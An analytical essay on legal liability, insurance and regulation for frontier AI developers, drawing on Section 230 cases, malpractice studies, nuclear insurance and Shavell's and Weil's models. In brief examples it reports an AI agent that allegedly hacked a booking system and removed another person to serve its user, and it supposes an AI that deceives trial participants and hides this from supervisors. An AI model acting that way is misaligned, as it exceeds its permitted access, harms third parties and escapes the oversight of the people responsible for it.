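In 1995 an anonymous America Online user advertised offensive T-shirts about the Oklahoma City bombing and gave Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran got many threatening calls and complained repeatedly to the company, but more posts appeared. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected the company even after it knew about the posts. Zeran could sue only the person who wrote them, and nobody ever identified that person. The hospital would be in the same position if Congress gave AI developers similar protection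 and nobody could find the intruder.

Congress took 22 years to make its first large exception to Section 230, letting victims of sex trafficking sue platforms in some cases. Courts have also allowed some claims about a platform's own design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), for example, parents could sue over a filter that displayed a driver's speed and allegedly encouraged their sons to drive too fast.

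Platforms kept moderating after they became immune from lawsuits over users' posts, because advertisers and users dislike abusive sites. Those pressures offer much less protection to someone like Zeran, whose complaint didn't threaten AOL's sales.

### Did doctors become less careful?

These laws each applied to the whole country at once, so none of them is a clean test of whether weaker liability makes people less careful. Medical malpractice is a better test because American states changed their laws at different times. Researchers can compare patients' outcomes in states that changed the law with outcomes elsewhere over the same years.

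Many states have capped damages for pain and suffering, which lowers what a careless doctor or hospital can owe. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that preventable injuries in hospitals rose after states adopted such caps. An earlier draft, discussed on the law review site Jotwell in 2015, compared five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas) with 26 that did not. In the five states, a broad range of preventable injuries gradually rose by 10 to 15 per cent, but deaths didn't visibly rise.

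The result is somewhat surprising because doctors bear little of the cost of their mistakes. Only about 2 per cent of patients injured by negligence sue, most doctors have insurance, and an individual doctor's premium usually doesn't depend on past claims. Zabinski and Black relied on hospital billing records, which miss some injuries, and they accept that some other change in the five states might have caused the rise.

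*Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Healthcare Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2015) used hospital records from 1977 to 2005 and found that caps had almost no effect on the quality of care. It also studied a change in how courts judged doctors. Courts had traditionally used local customs as the standard, but about 16 states switched to a national standard during those years. In states where care had been worse than average, the switch raised the standard doctors had to meet, and care improved considerably. The table gives the study's simplest estimates, converted from logarithms to percentages.

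| Measure (a fall is an improvement) | After the legal standard rose | After a damages cap |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital deaths from selected conditions | 7% lower | 1% higher |
| Avoidable hospital admissions | 42% lower | Less than 1% lower |
| Injuries to mothers in childbirth | 33% lower | 8% lower |
| Preventable complications of delivery | 33% lower | 5% lower |

Chance could explain all the changes in the last column. In states where care had been better than average, the national standard arguably allowed doctors to do less, but there was no clear sign that they did.

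One explanation for the weak effect of caps, from Frakes and Jena, is that most doctors already comply when the law asks them only to follow customary practice, so a smaller penalty changes little. They compare a cap to a lower speeding fine, and the national standard to a new speed limit.

The two teams' findings on caps conflict less than they seem to. Zabinski and Black counted mostly non-fatal mishaps, such as avoidable infections, while two of the four measures in the table are deaths and hospital admissions. Frakes and Jena's hospital records end in 2005, when the last of the five states in Zabinski and Black's study adopted its cap, so they could hardly have shown a decline that took years to appear.

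Most other research tends to support Frakes and Jena. In *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, a review paid for by a hospital association, Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) examined more than 100 pieces of evidence and concluded that caps generally don't harm patients. They warn that some studies may have found no effect only because they were too imprecise to detect one. Two of the studies they cite, both by Frakes and Gruber, come close to testing full immunity, because active-duty patients treated on American military bases can't sue for malpractice. In 2019 Frakes and Gruber found that doctors there ordered fewer tests and spent less on these patients in hospital. In 2020 they found no detectable effect on birth outcomes. The evidence outside medicine is just as mixed. Some researchers found more road deaths after New Zealand and Quebec stopped injured people from suing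 careless drivers, according to Jotwell, while studies of American states found no effect.

These studies don't show that liability is useless for AI, because doctors have other reasons to be careful. They see the people they might hurt, and they can lose their licences. An AI developer in the hospital's case has neither restraint. A cap on damages for pain and suffering is also a milder reform than a law that bars the claim. Care improved when courts began to expect more of doctors, which is the more useful finding for legislators. Better standards for AI developers could therefore matter more than changes to the size of awards. But patients could still sue doctors who fell below the national standard, so a law that set a high standard for AI and barred lawsuits would need some other way to enforce it.

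### What insurers will cover

If developers remain liable, insurers might do some of the enforcement. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) tries to explain why insurers make their clients safer only in some cases. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the answer, though it didn't fund the research.

Insurance can make a company less careful because someone else pays for its accidents, a problem called moral hazard. An insurer can counter this by inspecting the client, charging more for risky behaviour, leaving the client to pay part of each loss or refusing coverage. Accidents fall only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Some insurers have written safety codes and paid for safety research. Others have underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information.

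Trout argues that insurers have most to contribute where companies would otherwise take too little care. The market gives companies some reason to avoid injuring their customers, since sales would suffer, but much less reason to prevent rare, enormous accidents that harm strangers. Trout gives further reasons for frontier developers to neglect such accidents: they are racing for market share, the benefits of safety research spread to competitors, and founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. An insurer must hold enough capital for bad years, so it has to consider disasters that a company's managers may never see during their time in charge.

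That gives insurers a possible role, but they played little part in late 2025. Trout reports that AI developers' ordinary policies probably covered most small losses. Professional liability insurance might pay if a careless developer's AI agent gave a client wrong information, and general liability insurance might pay if AI inside a physical product injured someone. Few policies mentioned AI, and courts usually read ambiguous policies in the customer's favour. But insurers had begun adding explicit exclusions, and Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, was about to release exclusions for generative AI. Tran notes that some large insurers were instead trying out policies for chatbot errors.

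Catastrophes were mostly uninsured. Policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit what the insurer pays for any one error. The developer in the hospital's case might have had some cover for a single attack. If an intruder had used the same model to shut down hospitals across a state, the insurer could have cited the infrastructure exclusion. Even if that exclusion hadn't applied, the claim would soon have reached the policy's limit.

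### Strict, limited and exclusive

Trout proposes making a developer's liability strict, limited and exclusive for a narrow set of catastrophes that hurt people other than the developer's customers.

Under strict liability, victims wouldn't have to argue about standards of care, which nobody has settled. The limit on what the developer owes would make the risk easier to insure. Under exclusive liability, victims could claim only against the developer, not its chip supplier or the business that used its model. One insurer would then monitor one company, and the parties wouldn't spend years arguing over shares of the blame.

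All three features closely resemble parts of the nuclear scheme, and the cap has the same drawback, which is that victims or taxpayers bear any losses above it. Exclusivity is also harder to justify for AI. If a business removed a model's safeguards and connected the model to a power grid, a fully exclusive rule would let victims sue only the developer. A better rule would let the developer recover money from anyone who deliberately disabled its safeguards.

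Under Trout's rules, victims who might lose a lawsuit today would probably win, but their damages would be capped. SB 3444 would have taken away the lawsuit without replacing it. Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability discourages models that mostly benefit people other than their developers. That objection is weaker against Trout's rules because they would cover only catastrophes and cap what developers pay. The rules wouldn't cover the attack on one hospital, so the hospital's negligence claim wouldn't change.

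Trout doesn't expect the market to produce the necessary insurance unaided. He suggests a law requiring the main developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialised insurer that they own together, known as a mutual. Giving one insurer a monopoly would stop developers from shopping for the least demanding insurer, the problem that undermined the factory audits in Gujarat. The law would also bar a developer from using an insurer it alone owned, since the company would then be promising to pay itself.

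A weakness of a mutual insurer is that its owners would be fierce competitors, and they would have to let its inspectors see models that they hide from each other. They might also need antitrust guidance, because raising premiums on the most capable models would affect when all of the owners release them.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Nuclear insurers began with very little loss data, as AI insurers would, so a lack of data doesn't by itself rule out a scheme, though it does limit how much cover insurers will sell. The average nuclear site now pays about $1.5 million a year for its $500 million of private cover, or 0.3 per cent, a price insurers can base on decades of operation. Past losses are a weaker guide to future ones for AI, because a model may behave differently after an update and criminals keep looking for new ways to misuse it, whereas a reactor changes slowly.

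The small number of companies is a more practical obstacle. Khan counted about five frontier laboratories. If each contributed what the owner of one reactor does, together they would raise $790 million, less than the $1 billion property-damage threshold for a catastrophe under California's SB 53. To match the reactor owners' $15 billion, each laboratory would have to promise $3 billion. Trout thinks the largest developers have enough assets to pay for very large losses, but a startup that reached the frontier might not. Congress could let newcomers pay less at first, but it would have to make up the difference from another source.

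The worst AI loss would be even harder to cover. A reactor accident happens in one place, and the other reactors can keep earning money to pay for it. Copies of an AI model run in many places at once, so one flaw could cause losses in thousands of organisations on the same day. The flaw might also force all developers of similar models to stop selling them, just when the pool needed their contributions.

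Some of the victims would probably be abroad. Countries that operate reactors have spent decades negotiating treaties on nuclear compensation, but no similar treaties exist for AI. Tran doubts that governments should simply copy nuclear or vaccine schemes, because public money would then back a private technology that may not provide the kind of public good that vaccination does. That is a good reason to make developers fund the pool themselves, though it leaves open who should pay when the pool runs out.

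The comparison with nuclear power is weakest on government inspection. Commercial reactors in the United States need a federal licence to operate, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at every operating plant and can order one to shut down. The cap on nuclear liability therefore applies to companies that the commission already controls closely. AI developers need no licence to release a model, and CAISI tests their models only by agreement. Congress could create a similar cap with a short bill, but a similar inspectorate would take years to build.

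## Does legal certainty weaken the incentive to be careful?

Nuclear plant owners have capped liability, but they also have federal inspectors on site. Whether a similar cap or shield would make an AI developer less careful depends on what else pushes it to be careful. Economists developed a fairly simple way to work this out decades before the current debate.

### Shavell's four considerations

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, identified four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: whether the government or the company knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. He thought liability suited the typical accident, while activities with major hazards to health or the environment needed direct regulation.

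A frontier developer usually knows more about its models than any official does. This favours liability, which leaves decisions about precautions to the better-informed party. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell imagined a regulator that can't tell companies apart and so sets one standard for all of them. The most dangerous companies then take too little care and the safest take too much. That is less of a problem with about five frontier laboratories, because a regulator with enough staff could study each one. A rule can also make a company guard against a danger it underestimates, which liability can't do. The government may know things about such dangers that developers don't, for example from classified intelligence about who is trying to build a weapon.

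Whether a developer could pay for a disaster depends on its size. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), so it could cover a $10 billion loss, though it had also committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. Nobody could cover a loss in the trillions. Insurance wouldn't add much for the largest companies. Trout puts the most any company can buy commercially at about $20 billion, and OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of cover, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the think tank CSIS. Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophe could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

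Developers could also escape many lawsuits. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) points out that if an intruder uses an AI tool to find a weakness and write the attack code, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. AI agents make this problem worse. Mukherjee and Chang describe an agent that creates other agents to do parts of its job, which makes it hard to connect what any of them did to a human decision.

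Other harms are too small to justify a lawsuit. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a man in Australia who asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. A lost place in a class isn't worth a lawyer's fee, even if a cheap safeguard would have prevented thousands of similar incidents. The standard remedy for harms that often go unpunished is to multiply the damages, according to Shavell's survey of the field, *Liability for Accidents* (2008). If only one victim in four can trace the harm and sue, a court would have to award four times the loss to give the company the right incentive.

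Administrative cost matters least here, because there are so few frontier developers that regular inspection would be cheap compared with the harm at stake. Shavell's survey cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. But it spends that money only after someone is hurt, whereas a regulator has to check everyone all the time. In *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012), Shavell adds that inquiries under negligence law should tend to be more detailed than a regulator's for this reason.

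### A $40 million precaution

Suppose a precaution costs $40 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion harm from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The expected harm (the chance multiplied by the loss) falls from $100 million a year to $40 million. The precaution is worth taking because it costs less than the $60 million of expected harm it prevents each year.

In this example, the developer knows the odds and picks whichever option costs it less, ignoring its reputation and conscience. The table shows its expected yearly cost, including the precaution, in millions of dollars. The last column shows the expected loss that victims would bear themselves, given the developer's choice.

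| Legal rule | Without the precaution | With it | Does the developer take it? | Loss left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 100 | 80 | Yes | 0 |
| Strict liability, capped at $5 billion | 50 | 60 | No | 50 |
| Negligence with the same cap, if the precaution meets the standard of care | 50 | 40 | Yes | 40 |
| Immunity for publishing a document | 0 | 40 | No | 100 |

Under strict liability the developer pays for all the harm, so its costs match society's and it takes the precaution.

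With the cap, the company pays for only half the harm. The precaution now saves it $30 million in expected damages but still costs $40 million, so the company skips it. It would make the same choice under any cap below about $6.7 billion. It would also do so without a cap if it had only $5 billion in assets, or if there were a one-in-two chance that the victims would never work out whom to sue.

The cap weakens the incentive to be careful less under a negligence rule. A developer that meets the standard of care owes nothing, even if the harm happens anyway, so spending $40 million removes the whole $50 million of expected damages. The developer would take the precaution unless the cap fell below $4 billion. But the incentive depends on the court expecting this particular precaution. People harmed despite the precaution would also get no compensation.

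If the developer were immune from liability, spending $40 million on the precaution would not save it any damages. Illinois's SB 3444 came close to granting such immunity, at least where skipping the precaution would be careless but not reckless.

The developer knows what it would be liable for in all four rows, yet it takes the precaution in only two. The incentive to be careful weakens when the developer keeps the savings from carelessness while other people bear the losses, and legal certainty alone does not cause this. Real companies also care about their customers and reputations. Similar concerns may be one reason that caps on malpractice damages had mostly weak effects on doctors.

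### Adding a rule, then a new precaution

If a law requires the precaution and the government enforces it, the developer complies under all four liability rules. To guarantee compliance, the expected penalty has to exceed what the developer saves by disobeying. It saves $40 million a year under immunity but only $10 million under capped strict liability, because the damages it can expect to pay offset most of the savings. Weakening liability therefore makes a safety rule harder to enforce.

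California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would be too small in either case if the court counted only one violation. The FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day could reach $365 million over a year, which would be enough even under immunity if the developer thought it had at least a one-in-nine chance of paying.

A year later, researchers invent a filter that costs $10 million a year and would cut the chance of harm from 0.4 per cent to 0.1 per cent. It would prevent $30 million of expected harm, an even better return than the first precaution, but the rule doesn't mention the filter. The developer's expected yearly costs, again in millions, now include the $40 million it must spend to follow the rule.

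| Legal rule | Without the filter | With it | Does the developer add it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 80 | 60 | Yes |
| Strict liability, capped at $5 billion | 60 | 55 | Yes |
| Negligence with the same cap, if courts expect the filter | 60 | 50 | Yes |
| Negligence, if courts don't yet expect it | 40 | 50 | No |
| Complete defence for following the rule | 40 | 50 | No |

The numbers in the last two rows are the same but would soon diverge. Under negligence, an expert witness can persuade a jury that a reasonable developer would have bought the filter, and a developer that expects this will buy it early. Under a complete defence, liability gives the developer no reason to buy the filter until someone amends the rule. In a field where useful safeguards appear every few months, such a defence would do most of its harm after the first year.

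### Lehane and accountability afterwards

OpenAI's Lehane wants a stronger CAISI so that policy can prevent harm "rather than relying primarily on accountability afterward". The argument is strong for catastrophes. Damages can't revive the dead, and a developer that could never pay for a pandemic has little financial reason to care whether the damages would equal everything it owns or ten times that. A federal evaluator with access to classified information might find the danger before release.

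But liability also affects companies before any harm occurs. In the first table, the developer facing strict liability spends $40 million in a year when nothing has gone wrong, because it might be sued. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who called SB 3444 "near total protection", writes in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that companies' decisions are shaped by "the expectation of liability, not the actual damage awards".

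Lehane could answer that the prospect of liability is a weak restraint on a company in a race, because it works only if managers believe in the 1 per cent chance and care about a lawsuit that may arrive after they have left. Weil admits that some developers might blunder ahead regardless. A mandatory test would apply whatever the managers believed or cared about. But under OpenAI's blueprint a developer could ignore the result, so the threat of a lawsuit would still matter. Lehane's argument is a good reason to add testing but not to reduce liability, and the word "primarily" suggests that Lehane wasn't claiming otherwise.

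### What unclear standards cost

The better argument for protection is that vague law leads companies to waste money. In the negligence row of the first table, the court knows the right precaution and can see whether the developer took it, but real courts make mistakes. Shavell's survey cites work by Craswell and Calfee showing that companies may respond to this uncertainty by taking too much care, because extra spending reduces the chance that a court wrongly finds them negligent.

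Suppose there is no cap and the developer takes the $40 million precaution, but there is a 50 per cent chance that a jury would wrongly call it careless if the harm happened anyway. Its expected damages are then $20 million a year. A consultant offers, for $10 million, to produce impressive paperwork that would cut the chance of a mistaken verdict to 20 per cent. The developer buys the paperwork because it cuts expected damages by $12 million, even though it prevents no accidents and a clear standard would have saved the $10 million.

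Differing state rules add to the problem. AI Frontiers argued in 2025 that judges and state legislators lack the tools to make AI liability consistent or fair. Small companies also can't spread legal bills over billions in revenue, and some may decide not to enter the market.

However, legislators can make liability clearer without lowering damages. Strict liability is clearer than negligence because the court doesn't have to decide what reasonable care was. Legislators could also publish a list of required precautions and say that courts may expect more. Developers might still worry about what else a court would expect, but legislators could reduce that worry by telling courts which precautions an agency had considered and rejected, and why.

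The argument about small firms is also weak when applied to catastrophic harm. A start-up with $1 billion in assets can lose at most $1 billion. In the first example, skipping the precaution would cost it an expected $10 million a year under strict liability, while taking it would cost $44 million. A negligence rule wouldn't give it enough reason to take the precaution either. Such a company may face too much legal uncertainty over everyday harms and still have far too little reason to prevent a disaster. Reducing its paperwork makes sense, but relieving it of liability for catastrophes would give it even less reason to prevent them.

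### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil wants tort law at the centre of AI governance, with strict liability for developers and regulation to fill the gaps. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay in Noema magazine, that best practice may not be good enough, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems safe. A developer could install the best available safeguards and still release a model that helps someone shut down a city's power grid. The sensible precaution might be to delay the release, but courts rarely consider whether a company should have done that.

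Weil compares this to a driver who hits someone with a large SUV. A court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger or a smaller car would have been enough. Shavell calls this the difference between care and activity. A negligence rule can make each trip safer but doesn't make drivers pay for the risk that remains, so they drive too much. Shavell notes that the same problem affects research and development, which courts would also find hard to include in a standard of care.

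Suppose the developer facing the $40 million precaution would earn $60 million a year from releasing the model, before paying for precautions or harm. Under negligence, the developer takes the precaution, releases the model and keeps $20 million. But $40 million of expected harm remains, so the release leaves society $20 million worse off. Under strict liability, the developer would also have to pay for that harm, so it would not release the model.

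Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability is that developers don't capture all the benefits of their models. If users gain $50 million a year beyond what they pay, releasing the model leaves society $30 million better off, but strict liability still prevents the release. Weil replies that governments should subsidise those benefits directly and make developers pay for the risks. But in practice, an agency would have to measure benefits spread over millions of people, and a developer would face certain liability in exchange for a subsidy that Congress might never pass.

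### Paying for near misses

Strict liability doesn't solve the problem of harm too large for developers to pay for. Weil proposes charging them for that risk when a smaller accident reveals it. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial for a dangerous drug can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or pressures them into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug causes $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, so ordinary damages come to $10 million.

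The jury also finds that deploying a system that would behave this way carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Each participant would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. The developer would have to take the catastrophe into account even though it could never have paid for one.

The calculation is very sensitive to a probability that nobody can measure well. If the jury put the chance at 0.02 per cent, each participant's punitive award would fall to $2 million. Weil accepts that this is a formidable problem but says a regulator deciding how strict to be must make a similar guess before seeing how the system fails. That is a fair reply, although a regulator, unlike a jury, can revise its guess later. Large awards based on uncertain findings could also lead to the wasteful precaution that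 Craswell and Calfee described.

Punitive damages this large also face a constitutional obstacle. In the clinical trial, they would be 200 times the ordinary damages, and the U.S. Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards more than nine times the ordinary damages would be lawful. Punitive damages also normally require malice or recklessness. Courts or legislatures could change that requirement, as Weil proposes, but a state statute can't override the constitutional limit. Courts might not even accept strict liability without a new statute. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful.

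Weil's scheme also needs enough near misses. If 1,000 occur for every catastrophe, punitive damages can account for a disaster 1,000 times larger than the most a developer can insure, or $20 trillion using Trout's insurable limit of $20 billion. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, that maximum falls to $200 billion. A developer that would owe $2 billion if it revealed a near miss would also have a strong reason to hide it, so the scheme would need mandatory incident reports and serious penalties for concealment.

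Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could also hurt the people it is meant to protect. People often already have insurance against injury. If developers must insure against the same injuries, total insurance costs rise, and the public may lose more from this than it gains in safety. This is a good objection to strict liability for everyday harms, but a weaker one for catastrophes, because people's own policies are unlikely to cover much of the loss.

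Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises the advocacy group's model bill, which is meant to keep strict liability within that narrower area. Frontier developers would be strictly liable for harm involving at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The harm could come from one event or add up over any 12 months. The bill would increase liability at thresholds similar to those SB 3444 used to remove it. Developers couldn't use contracts to shift this liability to their customers, and existing negligence claims would survive. The hospital might even be able to claim under strict liability if a court treated its nine-day shutdown as a significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

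The model bill doesn't deal with near misses, though, so Weil's criticism of Anthropic's 2024 proposal applies to it too. Weil objected to that proposal because it imposed liability only after an actual catastrophe, when the developer might be bankrupt and the courts might not be working.

### Rules below, liability above

Shavell's model supports Ramakrishnan's view that regulation and liability make up for each other's weaknesses. A rule sets a minimum for companies that expect to escape a lawsuit or can't pay for the harm. Liability then pushes the more dangerous companies above that minimum, because they know more than the regulator about the risks they create. In the second table, the rule led to the first precaution and liability led to the filter.

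In the model, the best minimum standard is usually lower when companies also face liability than when regulation works alone. The regulator can be less strict because the threat of lawsuits provides some of the incentive to be careful. A legislature that creates a safe harbour by making compliance a complete defence removes that incentive, so it should demand more from developers. SB 3444 did the reverse by combining immunity with documents that nobody had to evaluate.

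Developers can object that this makes them pay twice, first to follow an expensive rule and again when a jury with no technical training orders them to pay for not doing something else. The jury may also be wrong. An agency might have left out a filter on purpose because it blocked too many legitimate requests from hospital technicians. But a court can give weight to a decision the agency actually made without assuming that it considered every omitted precaution. In the example, nobody had invented the filter when the agency wrote the rule, so the agency had made no decision about it.

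Shavell's result also has a limit, because liability never pushes a company above the minimum standard if the company is very unlikely to be sued or has very few assets compared with the harm it could cause. A developer with $500 million in assets, for example, would save only $1.5 million a year in expected damages by buying the $10 million filter. For companies like that, and for disasters no one could pay for, the minimum standard has to provide nearly all the incentive to be careful.

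### Between full exposure and immunity

A legislature that wants to reward compliance can attach conditions that help preserve the incentive to be careful. A useful test of these conditions is whether they would lead developers to adopt a new filter. Developers have little reason to adopt one while their old precautions fully protect them from liability.

Legislators could make a presumption of reasonable care expire. Suppose the presumption is strong enough to defeat most claims, lasts a year, and can be renewed only after a fresh assessment. If researchers invent the filter halfway through the year, the developer has little reason to install it until the remaining six months are up. The filter prevents $30 million of expected harm a year, so each month of delay costs $2.5 million. The average delay costs $15 million with a one-year presumption and $7.5 million with a six-month one. Legislators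 could compare that saving with the cost of assessing models twice as often. The protection should also end early if the developer releases a substantially more capable model. Expiry does not improve safety if the new assessment uses the old list of precautions.

Another design takes protection away from a developer that conceals a danger or knows of one and does nothing. If the developer's own staff had tested the filter, recommended it and heard nothing back, the developer would lose its defence. This deals with the worst conduct and places little burden on careful companies. But a developer can avoid knowing about a danger by not looking for it, so the statute should also remove protection from a developer that skipped the tests that would have revealed the danger. It should also let courts order a company to hand over its records, because victims can't otherwise prove that the company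 hid a report.

Compulsory insurance instead makes the developer pay for risk every year. If the insurer can see how careful the developer is, it charges about $100 million without the original precaution and $40 million with it, before adding its own costs. The developer then has the same incentive as under full strict liability, even if it couldn't have paid for the harm itself. Trout cites research on environmental harm, including a study of drilling companies, which found that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. But the Institute for Law & AI told California's working group on frontier AI in its *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) that insurance is unlikely to make companies bear the costs they impose on others if nobody can make them pay for harm.

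It also fails if the insurer can't tell careful developers from careless ones. If the premium is $100 million either way, the precaution costs the developer $40 million and saves it nothing. Schwarcz and Wolff think this is likely, because it happened in cyber insurance. Insurers there relied on long questionnaires that missed important technical details, and they set most premiums by a client's revenue or industry. They failed to foresee a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, then doubled or tripled many premiums. Some of the lawyers they supplied after a breach didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, in case victims used the information in court.

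Others are more hopeful. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard, and Sharkey and Abraham (2025), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect the insurance market to cover AI as it has covered other new kinds of liability. So far it has provided little cover. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers filed to exclude AI from policies in 2026, while specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. A law requiring $10 billion of cover would stop any developer that couldn't find an insurer or set aside its own money. Weil accepts that outcome and wants the required amount to rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, suggest covering the gap with catastrophe bonds,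 whose investors earn interest but lose money if a specified disaster happens.

Legislators could also require regular updates to the standard that earns protection. An agency might have to review the standard every six months, with the protection lapsing automatically if the agency missed the deadline. Developers that valued the protection would then want the agency to have enough staff, and would have a reason to tell it about new safeguards. Without the automatic lapse, they would gain from delay, because an old standard is usually cheaper to meet. The agency would also need to know what had gone wrong across the industry. Schwarcz and Wolff favour mandatory reporting for this reason, and argue that cyber insurers and governments would know far more today if such reporting had begun in cybersecurity 20 years earlier.
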